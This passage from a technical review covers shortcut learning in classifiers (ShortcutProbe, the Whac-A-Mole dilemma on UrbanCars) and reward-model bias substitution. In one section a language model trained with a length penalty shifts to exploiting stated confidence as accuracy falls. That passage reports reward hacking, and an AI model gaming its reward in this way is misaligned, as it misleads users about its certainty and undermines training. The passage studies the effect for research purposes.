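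Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) also try to avoid group labels in *ShortcutProbe*. For each class, they take held-out examples that the model assigns to it, rightly or wrongly. They look for features in the embedding that are enough to produce the prediction in both cases, such as a water background shared by real waterbirds and landbirds mistaken for them. They then retrain the model's last layer so that these features no longer predict the class. They choose the settings by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels.

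Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.6% to 83.4% on celebrity faces and from 22.0% to 75.0% on chest X-rays. On the X-rays, average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%.

Two details weaken the claim that the discovered features produced these gains. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that the standard validation set of Waterbirds is balanced across groups. ShortcutProbe retrains on half of that set. When Zheng and colleagues used training data instead, the improvement on Waterbirds was minimal. They attribute this to the scarcity of errors in the training data, but the balanced groups may also have contributed to the larger gain with validation data. On the chest X-rays, the method still helped when they replaced the discovered features with random ones.

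### Shortcuts that grow when another shrinks

Repairing one shortcut can make a model rely more on others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* when they tested existing repair methods on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two controlled cues (the background and a second object).

Alavi ran several methods on UrbanCars. The middle columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both cues pointed to the wrong answer.

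| Method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.3 | 10.1 | 61.4 | 20.0% |
| EIIL | 7.2 | 10.1 | 55.9 | 25.1% |
| Sebra | 3.8 | 14.8 | 23.2 | 60.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 88.5% |
| Alavi's method, with a hand-written list | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 94.1% |

With ordinary training, each cue largely compensates when the other misleads. An auditor who tested only the background would find a drop of 8 points and miss the drop of 61 when both cues mislead. EIIL, which also infers groups from a first model, hardly helped. With Sebra, the effect of the background shrank while that of the object grew, which is the pattern Li and colleagues describe. That increase may be due to chance, because Sebra's results varied widely over three runs. ShortcutProbe reduced both effects, so reducing one does not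 have to increase the other. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* proposes Last Layer Ensemble, a method designed to reduce several shortcuts together.

Reward models have a similar problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward that included a penalty for length:

new reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of text about a word long or less), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

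Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training had shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence, plausibly because a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, which add words. However, accuracy could also have fallen because shorter answers leave less room for working out a fact. The experiment covers one language model and one reward model, with four runs at each penalty.

Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. The oldest favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, penalised long answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues reduced biases related to length, certainty and answer position by removing one direction for each from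 the model's embedding. This did not work well for biases towards flattery or the style of particular language models.

Scoring a reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot reliably reveal such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can always distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has been replaced by another. Their proof constructs four cases that have identical scores and differ only in the initial language model, yet lead to different outcomes after training. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on removing biases from reward models or from training on preferences reported enough evidence to show that it had succeeded. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

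For classifiers, the equivalent is to rescore every predefined slice after a repair, including slices that had no gap before, and to run the search again on the repaired model. If two or more cues are known, the test set should also contain examples in which all of them mislead at once. These are rare in ordinary data. If two independent cues each mislead in 5% of cases, both mislead in only 0.25%, so finding 100 such examples at random would mean inspecting about 40,000. Editing images or making composites with the required cues usually takes less work.
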